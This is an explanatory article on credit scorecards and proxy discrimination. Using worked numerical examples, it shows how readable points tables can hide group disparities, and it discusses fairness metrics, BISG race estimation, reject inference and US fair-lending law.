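# Does a readable model guarantee understood behaviour? Evidence from proxy discrimination in credit scorecards

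## How a credit scorecard works, and what its points reveal

A credit scorecard is a table that lenders use to decide loan applications. Each row gives a fixed number of points for one fact about the applicant, such as a recent late payment or the length of time at an address. The lender adds up the points and refuses anyone whose total falls below a cut-off. *Best Practices for Responsible Machine Learning in Credit Scoring* (Valdrighi, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2024) traces scorecards to 1941, when Durand published credit formulas that gave applicants points for each year of age from 20 to 50, for being a woman, for working in a bank and for owning real estate. Modern scorecards usually take their points from logistic regression, a statistical method that estimates the probability of a yes-or-no outcome. FICO, the company behind the best-known American credit scores, uses it too, and gave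 interpretability as a reason for the choice, according to *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (Lipton, 2016).

A scorecard is attractive because anyone with the table can work through a decision by hand. But that person would not necessarily know which people the lender ends up refusing across all applicants, or whether those refusals make sense.

### Building one from a thousand loans

Suppose a lender has the records of 1,000 old loans, of which borrowers repaid 800 and defaulted on 200. (As Valdrighi and colleagues note, real files cover only applicants the lender accepted, because nobody observes how a refused applicant would have repaid.) The lender picks three inputs and divides each into bands. The figures below are fictitious, but the method is the one that *Facing the Challenges of Developing Fair Risk Scoring Models* (Szepannek and Lübke, 2021) applies to a public file of German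 bank loans.

| Input | Band | Repaid | Defaulted | Default rate | Weight of evidence | Points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base points | | | | | | 455 |
| Late payments, past two years | None | 560 | 80 | 12.5% | 0.560 | +15 |
| | One | 160 | 50 | 23.8% | −0.223 | −6 |
| | Two or more | 80 | 70 | 46.7% | −1.253 | −33 |
| Years at current address | Under 2 | 200 | 80 | 28.6% | −0.470 | −11 |
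| | 2 to under 6 | 280 | 70 | 20.0% | 0 | 0 |
| | 6 or more | 320 | 50 | 13.5% | 0.470 | +11 |
| Savings, in dollars | Under 500 | 320 | 120 | 27.3% | −0.405 | −8 |
| | 500 to 1,999 | 240 | 50 | 17.2% | 0.182 | +4 |
| | 2,000 or more | 240 | 30 | 11.1% | 0.693 | +14 |

The weight of evidence measures how far a band leans towards good loans or bad ones:

$$\text{WOE(band)} = \ln\left(\frac{\text{share of all repaid loans that fall in the band}}{\text{share of all defaulted loans that fall in the band}}\right)$$

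Borrowers with no late payments account for 560 of the 800 repaid loans, or 70%, and 80 of the 200 defaults, or 40%. The ratio of these shares is 1.75, and its natural logarithm is 0.56. A band with the same share of repaid loans as of defaults, such as two to six years at an address, gets zero. Szepannek and Lübke instead divide the share of defaults by the share of repaid loans, so positive numbers indicate higher risk, but the points come out the same.

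Drawing the bands takes judgment. Szepannek and Lübke used software to draw the first bands, then redrew those for four inputs by hand to make them more plausible. They also dropped the property input, because owners of real estate in their data defaulted at a rate of 46%, against 21% for people with no known property, and they could see no business reason for the pattern. Being able to spot and remove odd rows like this is an advantage of a readable model, but it also means that a finished scorecard looks sensible partly because its developers removed them.

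Next comes the regression. It works with odds, the probability of repayment divided by the probability of default, and more exactly with their logarithm:

$$\ln(\text{odds of repayment}) = b_0 + b_1 W_{\text{late}} + b_2 W_{\text{address}} + b_3 W_{\text{savings}}$$

Each *W* is the weight of evidence of the band the applicant falls into, and each *b* is a coefficient that the regression estimates from the old loans. Across the whole file the odds are 800 to 200, or 4 to 1, and their logarithm is 1.39. If the lender used only one input, its coefficient would be exactly 1, because a band's log-odds equal 1.39 plus its weight of evidence. With several inputs the information overlaps (people with little savings are often the people who pay late), and the regression adjusts the coefficients to avoid counting the same information twice. Suppose it gives 1.39 for *b*₀ and 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7 for the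 other coefficients. In the German scorecard the five coefficients ran from 0.76 to 1.10.

Log-odds are awkward to handle at a bank counter, so the lender rescales them. Szepannek and Lübke set 500 points to mean odds of 19 to 1 and let every further 20 points double the odds. On that scale

$$\text{score} = 500 + \frac{20}{\ln 2}\left(\ln(\text{odds}) - \ln 19\right)$$

The constants add up to the base of 455 points. Each band's points equal 28.85 (20 divided by ln 2) times its coefficient times its weight of evidence. For a clean payment record, that is 28.85 × 0.9 × 0.56, which rounds to 15 points.

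The lender chooses the cut-off, which the regression does not supply, by weighing how much loss it will accept against how much business it wants. In this example the cut-off is 460. That is 40 points below 500, so the odds of repayment halve twice, to 4.75 to 1, and about 17 in 100 borrowers at that score would default. A real lender would be stricter, but the invented file has far more defaults than a normal loan book. The same is true of the German file, where defaults make up 30% of the public version but made up around 5% in the original sources.

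### One applicant, worked by hand

An applicant has one late payment, has lived at her address for a year and has 2,500 dollars saved. Her score is 455 − 6 − 11 + 14 = 452, and her odds of repaying are about 3.6 to 1. The lender refuses her because her score is eight points below its cutoff. With one more year at the same address, she would have scored 463 and received the loan.

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act, the 1974 US statute against discrimination in lending, entitles a rejected applicant to the reasons for the decision. According to the legislative history quoted in Consumer Compliance Outlook's *Advanced Topics in Adverse Action Notices Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act*, the purpose is for people to learn, for example, that they had moved or changed jobs too recently, and not merely that they fell short of some standard. Lenders call these reasons "reason codes". *Comment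 for 1002.9*, from the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the federal agency that writes the detailed rules, describes two ways to compute them. The lender can compare the applicant's points on each input with the average among all applicants, or with the average among applicants who scored at or just above the cut-off. Either way, the inputs on which the applicant falls furthest below the average become the reasons.

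The choice of comparison group can change which reason comes first. If the 1,000 old borrowers stand in for all applicants, the averages are 3.4 points for late payments, 1.0 for address and 1.4 for savings. Our applicant is 12 points below average on address and 9.4 below on late payments, so address comes first. If people who scored between 460 and 465 averaged 10 points for late payments, −2 for address and −1 for savings, she would be 16 points below them on late payments and 9 below on address, so late payments would come first. Both reasons would appear in her letter, since the CFPB sets no fixed number and only advises against listing more than four. But the two methods, both permitted, would give different main reasons for her rejection from the same scorecard.

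The letter can also be brief. The lender must name the inputs that actually affected its decision, even if the applicant can't see how they relate to creditworthiness, but it doesn't have to explain how or why those inputs mattered. For example, it can simply list "length of residence" as a reason.

### What the law forbids

The law forbids or limits treating people differently because of a protected attribute. In US credit law, these attributes include race, colour, religion, national origin, sex, marital status, age and income from public assistance. A statistically sound scorecard may still use age, as long as older applicants do not lose points for it. Durand's bonus for women would be illegal today, and a reader could easily spot it in the table.

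That bonus is a clear case of disparate treatment, which means treating people differently because of a protected attribute, either openly or through a proxy. A proxy is a permitted input, or a combination of them, that carries information about a protected attribute into the score. Years at the current address would be a proxy for national origin if most applicants in the shortest band were recent immigrants, whether or not anyone planned it.

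Disparate impact is a different wrong, which arises when a neutral-looking rule falls more heavily on one protected group without sufficient justification. Unequal approval rates alone are not enough to establish it, because the lender may have a good reason for the rule. The US Supreme Court accepted such claims in employment in 1971 and in housing in 2015, but it has never decided whether the credit statute allows them. For almost fifty years Regulation B, which implements the statute, rested on the assumption that it did. The CFPB's *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026) reversed this. The new rule, in force since 21 July according to Husch Blackwell's *CFPB Finalizes Major Regulation B Overhaul* (2026), covers a neutral criterion only if it works as a proxy "designed or applied with the intention" of helping or harming people with a protected attribute.

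On 29 October the National Urban League and a Massachusetts association of community developers sued to overturn the change, according to *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* (Rouzer, 2026), an announcement for the plaintiffs' lawyers. It was the second such suit, according to Law360's *CFPB Faces 2nd Suit Over Bid To 'Erase' Fair Lending Rules*. Disparate impact remains a useful name for something a scorecard can do, whatever the courts decide and whoever may sue over it.

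In the new rule, the CFPB has removed from the official commentary a warning that neutral factors in a credit scoring system could still be challenged over their effects. The commentary still includes a statement about the formula itself, that credit scoring systems generally treat all applicants objectively and so avoid disparate treatment.

### Form, behaviour and three kinds of transparency

A scorecard's form is its rows, points and cut-off. Its behaviour is whom the lender approves, refuses or charges more when using it, and what errors result. That behaviour depends on both the form and who applies for credit.

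In a simulation, Szepannek and Lübke gave each borrower in the German file an artificial gender that tracked the state of the borrower's checking account, and kept gender out of the model. In one version, with a moderate link between gender and account status, women averaged 464 points and men 438. If the gender labels had been swapped, men would have scored higher on average, but the scorecard's printed table would have been the same.

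Lipton distinguishes three meanings of model transparency, and *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope (2026)* still sorts models under the same headings. Simulatability means that a person can work through the whole calculation from the inputs and parameters in reasonable time. Decomposability means that every input and parameter has an intuitive explanation. Algorithmic transparency concerns the training procedure, which can be proved to reach a unique solution for linear models but generally not for deep neural networks.

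The small scorecard above does well on all three, but not because it is linear. Lipton denies that linear models are inherently transparent, since nobody could simulate one with thousands of inputs, and a compact neural network might be easier to follow. Decomposability is even less certain, because a weight that looks self-explanatory can depend on what else is in the model. In Lipton's example, flu vaccination can be associated with higher or lower flu risk depending on whether the model also includes old age, infancy and weak immunity. Similarly, the scorecard assigns −11 points to a recent move in a model that also contains late payments and savings, and that value might be different if the model included rent.

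All three senses concern the model itself. In *Understanding from Machine Learning Models*, the philosopher Sullivan asks what a model lets anyone understand about the world, and she argues that simplicity matters less than evidence. Her opening example is Thomas Schelling's checkerboard model of segregation. Two kinds of coin sit on a board, and a coin moves if fewer than 30% of the coins around it are of its own kind. After a few rounds, the coins form separate blocks. The rules are simple, but until researchers gathered evidence that people choose homes in a similar way, the model showed only how segregation could arise, not why any actual city was segregated. Sullivan calls this lack of evidence link uncertainty.

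She then compares equally opaque neural networks. One classifies photographs of moles as cancerous or healthy, and it can add to understanding because doctors already know a good deal about how a mole's appearance relates to melanoma. Another guesses sexual orientation from dating-site portraits. Its builders took its success as support for a theory about prenatal hormones, but many of the features it used reflected grooming and how people pose for profile pictures. Because the networks are alike inside but differ in what connects them to the world, Sullivan's later work describes opacity as largely an external problem.

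Philosophers still argue over this account, and *Uncertainties about Link Uncertainty* (Jensen, 2026) is a recent example. The comparison of networks shows that understanding also requires a good link to the world, not that inner workings are irrelevant. This weaker conclusion is enough for a scorecard because its inner workings are already visible. The −11 points come from 280 old loans, 80 of which went bad. Moving house may strain a budget, or people in insecure jobs may both move and default more often, with the move itself being harmless. The table fits both explanations equally well, so a lender needs other evidence to tell which is true.

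### The claim, and what an overseer needs to know

People who favour readable models, among them the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin, often claim that readable parameters show what a system does. A stronger version of the claim adds that readable systems therefore need less oversight than neural networks and other opaque systems. That conclusion follows only if the parameters show what an overseer has to find out.

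FinRegLab's *AI FAQS*, a guide from a US research group for non-technical readers, treats transparency as access to whatever information a given party needs. These parties include the executives who commit capital, legal and risk teams, and regulators. Five questions cover most of what they might ask about a scorecard.

1. What score does this person get, and why?
2. What changes if an input changes?
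3. How do outcomes differ by group?
4. Why do they differ?
5. Would another model do better?

The first two questions can be answered directly from the points. Our applicant scores 452 because her savings do not quite offset one late payment and a recent move, and another year at her address would bring her to 463. Getting these answers from any opaque model would take more work. But the table shows only how a change affects the score, not how it affects the risk. Lipton points out that a borrower can improve her debt ratio by asking for higher credit limits and spending as before. This raises her score without changing her ability to repay.

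The other three require information that is not in the table. To compare outcomes by group, an overseer needs data on the applicants and some knowledge of which group each belongs to. To explain a gap, the overseer needs evidence about how group membership relates to the inputs and to repayment. Readability helps with this explanation. FinRegLab notes that a lender can detect a disparity with ordinary statistics but must find the inputs behind it before it can reduce it. A scorecard at least gives the lender a short list of inputs to check. To find out whether another model would do better, someone has to build it and run both models on the same loans.

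## Why the points alone do not determine how groups fare

Two lenders can use the same scorecard and cut-off and still approve very different shares of an ethnic group. The group's approval rate depends on the points, how many of its applicants fall into each band, and where the lender sets the cut-off.

### Where a gap in average scores comes from

An applicant's score is a base plus, for each input, a coefficient *c* times the input's value *x*. In a table of bands, *x* is 1 for an applicant in the band and 0 for everyone else, and *c* is the band's points. The average of a sum equals the sum of the averages, so a group's mean score follows the same formula, with the group's average inputs in place of one person's. Subtracting group B's mean from group A's removes the base, which everyone receives, and leaves

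$$\bar S_A - \bar S_B = \sum_j c_j\,(\bar x_{j,A} - \bar x_{j,B})$$

The average of a 0-or-1 input is the share of the group in that band. Each row therefore contributes to the gap its points times the difference between the two groups' shares, and the table gives only the points. A row worth 50 points adds nothing to the gap if both groups qualify at the same rate. The equation is exact even when the inputs are correlated.

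The terms can also partly offset each other. Suppose a clean payment record earns 40 points, and 80% of group A have one but only 70% of group B. That row puts group B 4 points behind on average. If an old account earns 30 points, and 75% of group A have one but 85% of group B, that row puts group B 3 points ahead, leaving it 1 point behind across the two rows. Skanderson and Ritter (2014), in *Fair Lending Analysis of Credit Cards*, a guide to testing card issuers' models, warn that an input may have a disparate impact when tested alone while the model as a whole has none. They suggest testing both the individual inputs and the whole model.

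### One scorecard at two branches

Suppose a lender gives 40 points for having no missed payment and 30 for an account older than five years, and sets the cut-off at 60, so an applicant needs both to get a loan. The lender has a coastal branch and an inland branch. Group A's applicants have the same profile at both branches, but many of group B's inland applicants arrived in the country recently and have young accounts. For simplicity, assume the two inputs are independent, so the share of a group that meets both conditions is the product of the shares that meet each one.

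| | No missed payment | Account over five years | Mean score | Approved at 60 | Ratio to group A | Approved at 40 | Ratio to group A |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group A, both branches | 80% | 75% | 54.5 | 60% | | 80% | |
| Group B, coastal | 75% | 72% | 51.6 | 54% | 0.90 | 75% | 0.94 |
| Group B, inland | 70% | 45% | 41.5 | 31.5% | 0.53 | 70% | 0.88 |

The ratio in the table is the adverse impact ratio, the approval rate of a protected group divided by that of the comparison group. It is 0.90 on the coast and 0.53 inland, although both branches use the same points and cut-off. Inland, the groups' mean scores differ by 13 points. Missed payments account for 4 of these (40 × 0.10) and account age for 9 (30 × 0.30), so account age contributes more to the gap even though it is worth fewer points.

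Lowering the cut-off to 40 lets in everyone with a clean payment record, regardless of account age. This raises the inland ratio from 0.53 to 0.88 without changing the mean scores.

The approval rate depends on how the inputs overlap, as well as on the points, the shares and the cut-off. Inland, 70% of group B have a clean record and 45% have an old account. If everyone with an old account also had a clean record, the lender would approve 45% of the group at a cut-off of 60. If the two overlapped as little as possible, it would approve 15%. The ratio of group B's approval rate to group A's would be 0.75 in the first case and 0.25 in the second, though the gap in average scores would be 13 points in both.

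Lenders also influence who applies. A lender that advertised only on the coast would have no inland applicants and would report a ratio of 0.90. The October lawsuit over Regulation B also concerns who applies. According to Rouzer, the new rule narrows a ban on discouraging applicants that had stopped lenders from avoiding Black communities when choosing where to open branches or advertise.

A lender can also apply a scorecard to some applicants and not to others. Skanderson and Ritter describe a 2012 settlement in which regulators alleged that American Express Centurion Bank had built separate scoring models for younger and older applicants. For eight months it used the new system only for people aged 35 and under. Nobody could have found that fault by examining the points. Other card issuers let the score decide only the clear cases and send marginal applicants to an underwriter, so no single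 cut-off applies to the marginal applicants.

### Measures that disagree

The adverse impact ratio comes from employment law. Federal guidelines (Code of Federal Regulations, 2024) treat a selection rate below four-fifths of the highest group's rate as evidence of adverse impact. In an example from Raghavan and Kim (2026), 67% of Black applicants and 90% of white applicants receive a benefit. The ratio is 74%, so under the rule the practice has a disparate impact on Black applicants. They observe that many computer scientists trying to build fair models use this "four-fifths rule" to measure compliance with discrimination law.

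Under the guidelines, a difference small enough to pass the rule can still count if it is both statistically and practically significant. Inland, at a cut-off of 40, the ratio of 0.88 passes. Chance alone would produce a gap that large about one time in four with 50 applicants in each group, but almost never with 1,000, so a regulator could still object in the larger case.

The guidelines may not last. In June the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel (2026) concluded that they rest on an unconstitutional reading of the employment statute. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission has sent a proposal to rescind them to the White House for review, according to Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*. The four-fifths figure used in credit was always borrowed from employment guidelines. When Skanderson and Ritter wrote, no US financial regulator had published guidance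 on how to test a scoring model for disparate impact or how large an impact had to be before it mattered.

*Equalizing Credit Opportunity in Algorithms* (Kumar, Hines and Dickerson, 2022) names another measure with a history in credit, the standardized mean difference. It is the difference between two groups' average outcomes divided by the standard deviation, which measures how widely outcomes spread. If the outcome is the score, the calculation does not use a cut-off.

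Other measures depend on who repays. Suppose that applicants with zero points have even odds of repaying and that every 20 points double the odds. Then about 50% of people with 0 points would repay, 74% with 30 points, 80% with 40 and 92% with 70. Suppose also that the score is calibrated by group, meaning that people with the same number of points have the same repayment rate in both groups. The results for 10,000 inland applicants from each group are as follows.

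| Inland branch | Group A, cut-off 60 | Group B, cut-off 60 | Group A, cut-off 40 | Group B, cut-off 40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approved | 60% | 31.5% | 80% | 70% |
| Adverse impact ratio | | 0.53 | | 0.88 |
| Standardized mean difference in scores | | 0.59 | | 0.59 |
| Refused, among people who would repay | 35% | 63% | 16% | 23% |
| Approved, among people who would default | 32% | 11% | 58% | 46% |
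| Default rate among approved applicants | 8% | 8% | 11% | 15% |

The lender can meet the four-fifths threshold by lowering the cut-off, but the standardized mean difference stays at 0.59. This is because the approval ratio describes decisions at one cut-off, while the standardized difference describes scores that the lender might later use for something else, such as setting interest rates. The size of the gap also depends on whether one compares approvals or refusals. At a cut-off of 40, group B's approval rate is 88% of group A's, but its refusal rate is one and a half times as high.

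The scorecard is perfectly calibrated, and at a cut-off of 60 the approved borrowers in both groups default at 8%. Yet the lender rejects 63% of the people in group B who would have repaid, compared with 35% in group A. At a cut-off of 40, the approved borrowers in group B default more often than those in group A, because more than half of group B's approved applicants have exactly 40 points, while three-quarters of group A's have 70. An auditor who saw only the results for this cut-off might conclude that the lender had been lenient towards group B, even though it treated every score alike.

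Better modelling would not remove the conflict, because it follows from arithmetic. Let *p* be the share of a group's applicants who would repay, *t* the share of those people whom the lender approves, *f* the share of would-be defaulters whom it approves, and *v* the share of approved borrowers who repay. Approved defaulters number (1 − *p*)*f* for every *pt* approved repayers, so

$$\frac{f}{t} = \frac{p}{1-p}\cdot\frac{1-v}{v}$$

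Suppose two groups have the same *v*, below 1, but repay at different rates overall. The right-hand side then differs between them, so *t* and *f* cannot both match. Inland, 85% of group A's applicants would repay and 78% of group B's. When repayment rates differ like this, a lender can equalize repayment among approved borrowers or the two error rates, but not all three unless it approves no defaulters.

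Kumar and colleagues report that higher courts generally expect plaintiffs to compare qualified applicants instead of raw approval rates. The result then depends on what "qualified" means. If it means people who would repay, the inland ratio at a cut-off of 60 is 0.57. If it means people with the same score, the gap disappears by definition, because an automated lender gives everyone with the same score the same answer. Comparing applicants with equal scores therefore cannot show whether the score itself is fair.

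Skanderson and Ritter avoid this circularity by starting from repayment. Researchers do find lower average scores for minority groups in commercial credit scores, but Skanderson and Ritter point out that this does not by itself mean anyone's score is inaccurate, because average risk may also differ between the groups. As a simple first check, they suggest plotting the odds of repayment against the score for each group separately. If the lines coincide, people with the same score carry the same risk whichever group they belong to. This is a calibration test, so the inland branch would pass it at either cut-off, even though the cut-off of 60 refuses most of group B's good payers. A lender that wants to know about refusals has to measure them separately.

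### Guessing race from a surname and an address

All these measures require data on which group each applicant belongs to, and most US lenders do not have that data for race. Regulation B forbids a lender to ask about race, colour, religion, national origin or sex. Mortgages are the main exception, since federal law requires mortgage lenders to collect and report race and sex. Other lenders may ask in order to test their own compliance, if applicants can decline to answer, but Kumar and colleagues say this is very uncommon. One explanation they report is that lenders fear the data would support claims against them. The Federal Reserve considered lifting the ban in 2003 but kept it, partly because lenders might use the information to discriminate.

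Regulators and lenders therefore estimate race. The CFPB's *Using publicly available information to proxy for unidentified race and ethnicity* (2014) sets out the method that the bureau then used, Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding (BISG). It combines two census facts. One is the share of people with surname *s* who belong to group *r*, written *p*(*r*|*s*). The other is the share of everyone in group *r* who lives in area *g*, written *q*(*g*|*r*). Bayes' theorem then gives

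$$P(r \mid s,g) = \frac{p(r \mid s)\,q(g \mid r)}{\sum_{r'} p(r' \mid s)\,q(g \mid r')}$$

where the sum runs over six racial and ethnic groups. In the bureau's example, 22.2% of Americans called Smith are Black, and 6.0% of Black adults live in California. Multiplying the two, and dividing by the total of the same product for all six groups, gives a Smith in California a 16.6% probability of being Black. Real calculations use much smaller areas than a state, usually a census block group.

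The formula assumes that, among people of the same race, surname is unrelated to where they live. In the CFPB's example, this assumption would fail if Black people named Jones particularly favoured a certain neighbourhood. *Principled Frequentist Estimation of Racial Disparity in Credit Approval under Unobserved Race* (2025) reports that Greengard and Gelman analysed the resulting bias and proposed replacing the assumption with joint counts of surname and place from state voter files.

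The bureau tested BISG on mortgage applications from 2011 and 2012, where applicants had reported their race. It dropped about 12% of the 216,798 applications, nearly all because the surname was not on the census list. For the rest, the method sorted people well. In 95% of pairs of one Black and one non-Black applicant, it gave the Black applicant the higher probability of being Black. For Native American and multiracial applicants it was close to useless, with correlations of about 0.05 between the estimate and what people reported. It also overestimated the Black share of applicants, at 7.5% against a reported 6.2%, probably because the census describes all residents and mortgage applicants are more likely to be white than their neighbours.

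Some analysts turn the probabilities into labels, for example by counting a person as Black at 80% or more. In the bureau's sample, only 4,630 of the 11,871 applicants who reported being Black reached that level, so this cutoff would miss 61% of them. The CFPB instead used the probabilities as weights, so an applicant with a 60% probability of being Black counts as 0.6 of a person in the Black approval rate.

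Weights can still hide a real gap. Suppose 100 applicants, 50 Black and 50 white, have the same surname and live on the same block, and a lender approves 30 of the Black applicants and 40 of the white ones. BISG gives all 100 the same probability, so the estimated approval rate is 70% for both groups. BISG can also exaggerate a gap. If the white residents of a poor, mostly Black district apply for loans more often than their Black neighbours, it will count some white refusals as Black ones.

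Lenders have stressed the exaggeration. After the car lender Ally agreed to pay $98 million to settle discrimination charges, a lenders' association commissioned a study that also used mortgage data with reported race. According to F&I and Showroom, a trade magazine for car dealers' finance offices, the study found that BISG inflated Black borrowers' disparities in interest by 87%. The sponsors clearly stood to benefit from that result, but checking the estimate against reported race is the right kind of test, since a method that ranks individuals well can still misestimate the gap between groups.

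Newer methods do better in some settings. McCartan, Fisher and their co-authors assume that, among people in the same place, surnames are related to an outcome only through race. Comparing people with different surnames in the same place can then reveal a racial difference that plain weighting would obscure. In North Carolina's voter file, which records race, their method cut the error in estimated racial differences in party registration by up to 84%. The assumption may be harder to defend for loans, since a surname can also be related to recent immigration or family wealth.

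### Loans that nobody made

The error rates in the inland table depend on whether the refused applicants would have repaid, which no lender knows. Statisticians call this the selective labels problem. A model learns from outcomes, called "labels", and the lender's earlier decisions determine which ones exist. The missing outcomes distort both the points and any later audit of them.

In a hypothetical pool of 1,000 applicants with a missed payment, 400 have steady jobs, and 360 of them would repay. Of the 600 without steady jobs, 300 would repay, so the repayment rate for the whole pool is 66%. A loan officer who asks about jobs but never records the answer lends only to the 400. The lender's file then shows 400 people with a missed payment and a repayment rate of 90%. If all applicants with a clean record received loans and 92% of them repaid, a missed payment seems to make little difference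 to repayment. On a scale where 20 points double the odds of repayment, a scorecard built from this file would deduct about 7 points for a missed payment, but the true difference among applicants is about 51 points.

The table of points would look tidy and match the lender's records. But if the scorecard replaced the loan officer, the lender would start approving people without steady jobs, and far more of them would default than it had expected from its records.

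An audit by group can go wrong in the same way. Suppose the officer asked only applicants from group B about their jobs. Group A's borrowers with a missed payment would then repay at 66% and group B's at 90%, even though applicants in both groups were equally risky. An auditor checking calibration would conclude that the scorecard underrates group B. With a different pattern of past refusals, the same test could make a biased scorecard look fair.

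Lenders try to fill the gap with reject inference, a family of methods for estimating whether refused applicants would have repaid. The simplest method fits a model to the accepted applicants, uses it to predict outcomes for the refused ones, and refits the model to everyone. This adds no information about how refused applicants would actually repay, so in the example the model would predict a 90% repayment rate for people who repay at 50%.

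Another method assumes that refused applicants default more often than accepted ones with the same score, by some factor that the analyst chooses. If the analyst chooses a factor of two, the estimated repayment rate for the 600 refused applicants is 80%, and the estimate for all 1,000 falls from 90% to 84%. That is closer to the true rate of 66%, but the analyst could not have learned from the lender's file that the right factor was five.

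Outside evidence helps more. A lender can buy credit-bureau records that show how people it refused repaid loans from other lenders. These records leave out anyone whom every lender refused, and the other lenders' loans may have had different sizes or interest rates. Skanderson and Ritter recommend that a lender entering a new market start with bought data, then rebuild its model once its own loans have run long enough. In their example, a lender builds a model on customers with good credit and then applies it to people with poor credit. The inputs that predict default may differ between the two populations, and the model may lack some inputs that matter more for one protected group than for another.

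The most direct remedy is to lend to a random sample of the applicants the scorecard would refuse. Inland, at a cut-off of 60, the lender refuses 10,850 of its 20,000 applicants. Approving 5% of them would add about 540 loans. Around 150 of these would default, a rate of 28%, compared with 8% for ordinary approvals. Group B accounts for 6,850 of the refusals, so a random sample would contain more applicants from group B than from group A.

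## How permitted inputs stand in for a protected attribute

A regression sets a scorecard's points by finding which inputs were associated with default in the past. If one group defaulted more often than another, and a permitted input is more common in that group, the regression puts some of the group difference into the points for that input. This can happen even if the lender doesn't know which group anyone belongs to.

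### One input, with the group left out

Suppose a lender has records of 4,000 old loans and a single input, whether the borrower moved house in the past two years. Half of the borrowers did. Group B makes up 50% of the movers and 25% of everyone else. The default rates below are invented for the example.

| | Group A | Group B | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did not move | 5% | 25% | 10% |
| Moved | 15% | 35% | 25% |

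Within each group, movers default 10 percentage points more often than non-movers. In the last column, the only one a lender without group data can see, the difference is 15 percentage points.

The extra 5 follow from a little algebra. Let *y* be 1 if a borrower defaults, *x* be 1 if she moved and *a* be 1 if she belongs to group B. Then

$$y = k + bx + ga + e$$

where *b* is 0.10, *g* is 0.20 and *e* is chance variation. Group membership also has a relationship to moving:

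$$a = m + dx + u$$

Here *d* is 0.25, because group B's share is 25 percentage points higher among movers, and *u* is whatever moving does not predict about membership. Putting the second equation into the first gives

$$y = (k + gm) + (b + gd)\,x + (gu + e)$$

Neither *u* nor *e* is correlated with *x*, so a regression of default with moving as the only predictor estimates *b* + *gd*, which is 0.10 + 0.20 × 0.25 = 0.15. Statisticians call the term *gd* omitted-variable bias, and here it makes up a third of the coefficient.

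The printed coefficient doesn't show this. It would also be 0.15 if moving raised default by 15 percentage points in both groups and the groups were otherwise equally risky. If moving made no difference within either group, its coefficient would still be 0.05 because of its link to group B. The bias can also make moving look safer than it is. If group B defaulted less often than group A among people with the same *x*, so that *g* were −0.20, the coefficient would be 0.05.

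Fagan (2025), in *Proxy Discrimination After Students for Fair Admissions*, gives an extreme case of this last kind. A bank predicts default from changes of surname and the number of joint bank accounts, and together the two inputs explain every difference in risk. A statistician then adds marital status, and the other two inputs stop mattering, because they predicted default only by indicating who was divorced. (With numbers that perfect, a real regression could not choose between the two inputs and marital status, since they would contain the same information.)

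*g* combines the effects of everything that affects repayment, differs between the groups and is missing from the model, such as having relatives who can help in a bad month. Its value therefore doesn't show that belonging to group B causes default. If the lender added family wealth as an input, *g* might shrink to zero, and the bias would disappear too. Johnson and two co-authors (2016) argue that fairness has a precise definition only when the analyst observes every relevant variable. No lender does, so "a third" applies to this model with its one input and might not hold for a model with more.

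The bias also affects people outside group B. Movers in group A default at 15%, but the model predicts 25% for them because half of all movers belong to group B. Non-movers in group B benefit because they default at 25% but the model predicts 10%. The formula for average scores in the previous section gives the effect on each group as a whole. About 67% of group B moved, compared with 40% of group A, so a coefficient of 0.15 produces a gap of 4 percentage points in average predicted default. A coefficient of 0.10 would produce a gap of 2.7 points.

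### Logistic regression behaves differently

The formula *b* + *gd* is exact for ordinary linear regression, but most scorecards use logistic regression, where leaving out a strong predictor changes the other coefficients even if that predictor is uncorrelated with the other inputs.

Suppose half of the people with a late payment belong to group B, as do half of those without one. A late payment then carries no information about group membership, so there is no proxy effect. Suppose also that in group A, 12% of people with a clean record default, against 27% of those with a late payment, and that in group B the rates are 50% and 73%. The difference in log-odds is 1 in both groups, which is worth about 29 points if 20 points double the odds. When the groups are pooled, the rates become 31% and 50%, and the difference in log-odds falls to 0.80, or 23 points. A scorecard that leaves out the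 group therefore deducts 6 points fewer for a late payment than one that includes it, because pooling averages the probabilities before they are converted to log-odds.

An auditor might add race to a logistic scorecard and see how the other coefficients change. Some of that change may be harmless, so comparing predicted default rates with and without race in the model is a safer way to measure a proxy effect than comparing points.

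### Putting the attribute in to take its effect out

Dropping the suspect input would remove the bias, but the lender would also lose the 10 percentage points that moving itself predicts. Pope and Sydnor (2011), in *Implementing Anti-discrimination Policies in Statistical Profiling Models*, proposed a way to remove the bias and keep that information. They tested it on data from a US programme that profiles unemployed workers, not on credit data.

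Prince and Schwarcz (2020), in *Proxy Discrimination in the Age of Artificial Intelligence and Big Data*, explain the method in two steps. The analyst first fits the model with the protected attribute included. In the example, this brings the coefficient on moving back to 0.10 and gives group membership its own coefficient of 0.20. The analyst then scores every applicant using the population's average value of the attribute. Group B makes up 37.5% of the file, so this adds 0.20 × 0.375, or 7.5 percentage points, to every prediction. The model now predicts 12.5% for non-movers and 22.5% for movers, regardless of group.

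The second step matters because deleting the group term alone would leave predictions of 5% and 15%. The lender would then expect 10% of its borrowers to default, when 17.5% do.

The new model predicts slightly worse than the model that never saw the group, because the link between moving and group B helped to predict default. Measured by squared error, it loses only a ninth as much accuracy as dropping the input would. Its predictions are still not right for each group. Group B defaults at 32% overall, but the new model predicts 19% and the original predicted 20%. In both models, the same score means a different risk in each group.

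The legal objection is to the first step, in which the lender has to put race into the regression to keep it from affecting the scores indirectly. Prince and Schwarcz accept that this is in a real sense explicit discrimination, meant to spare people the effects of discrimination, and they expect a constitutional challenge if a government required it. Gillis notes in the *University of Chicago Law Review* that lawmakers wrote many of the rules against credit discrimination to restrain human discretion, so the rules give little guidance about statistical models. A defender of the method could say that it never uses an applicant's race to score them, since two people with the same answers always get the same score. An opponent could reply that the lender used race data in setting how many points applicants lose for a recent move.

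There are practical objections too. Most lenders are not allowed to ask about race, so they would have to fit the model on estimates of race based on surnames and addresses. Prince and Schwarcz also worry that a lender who learns how well a protected attribute predicts default will be more tempted to use it.

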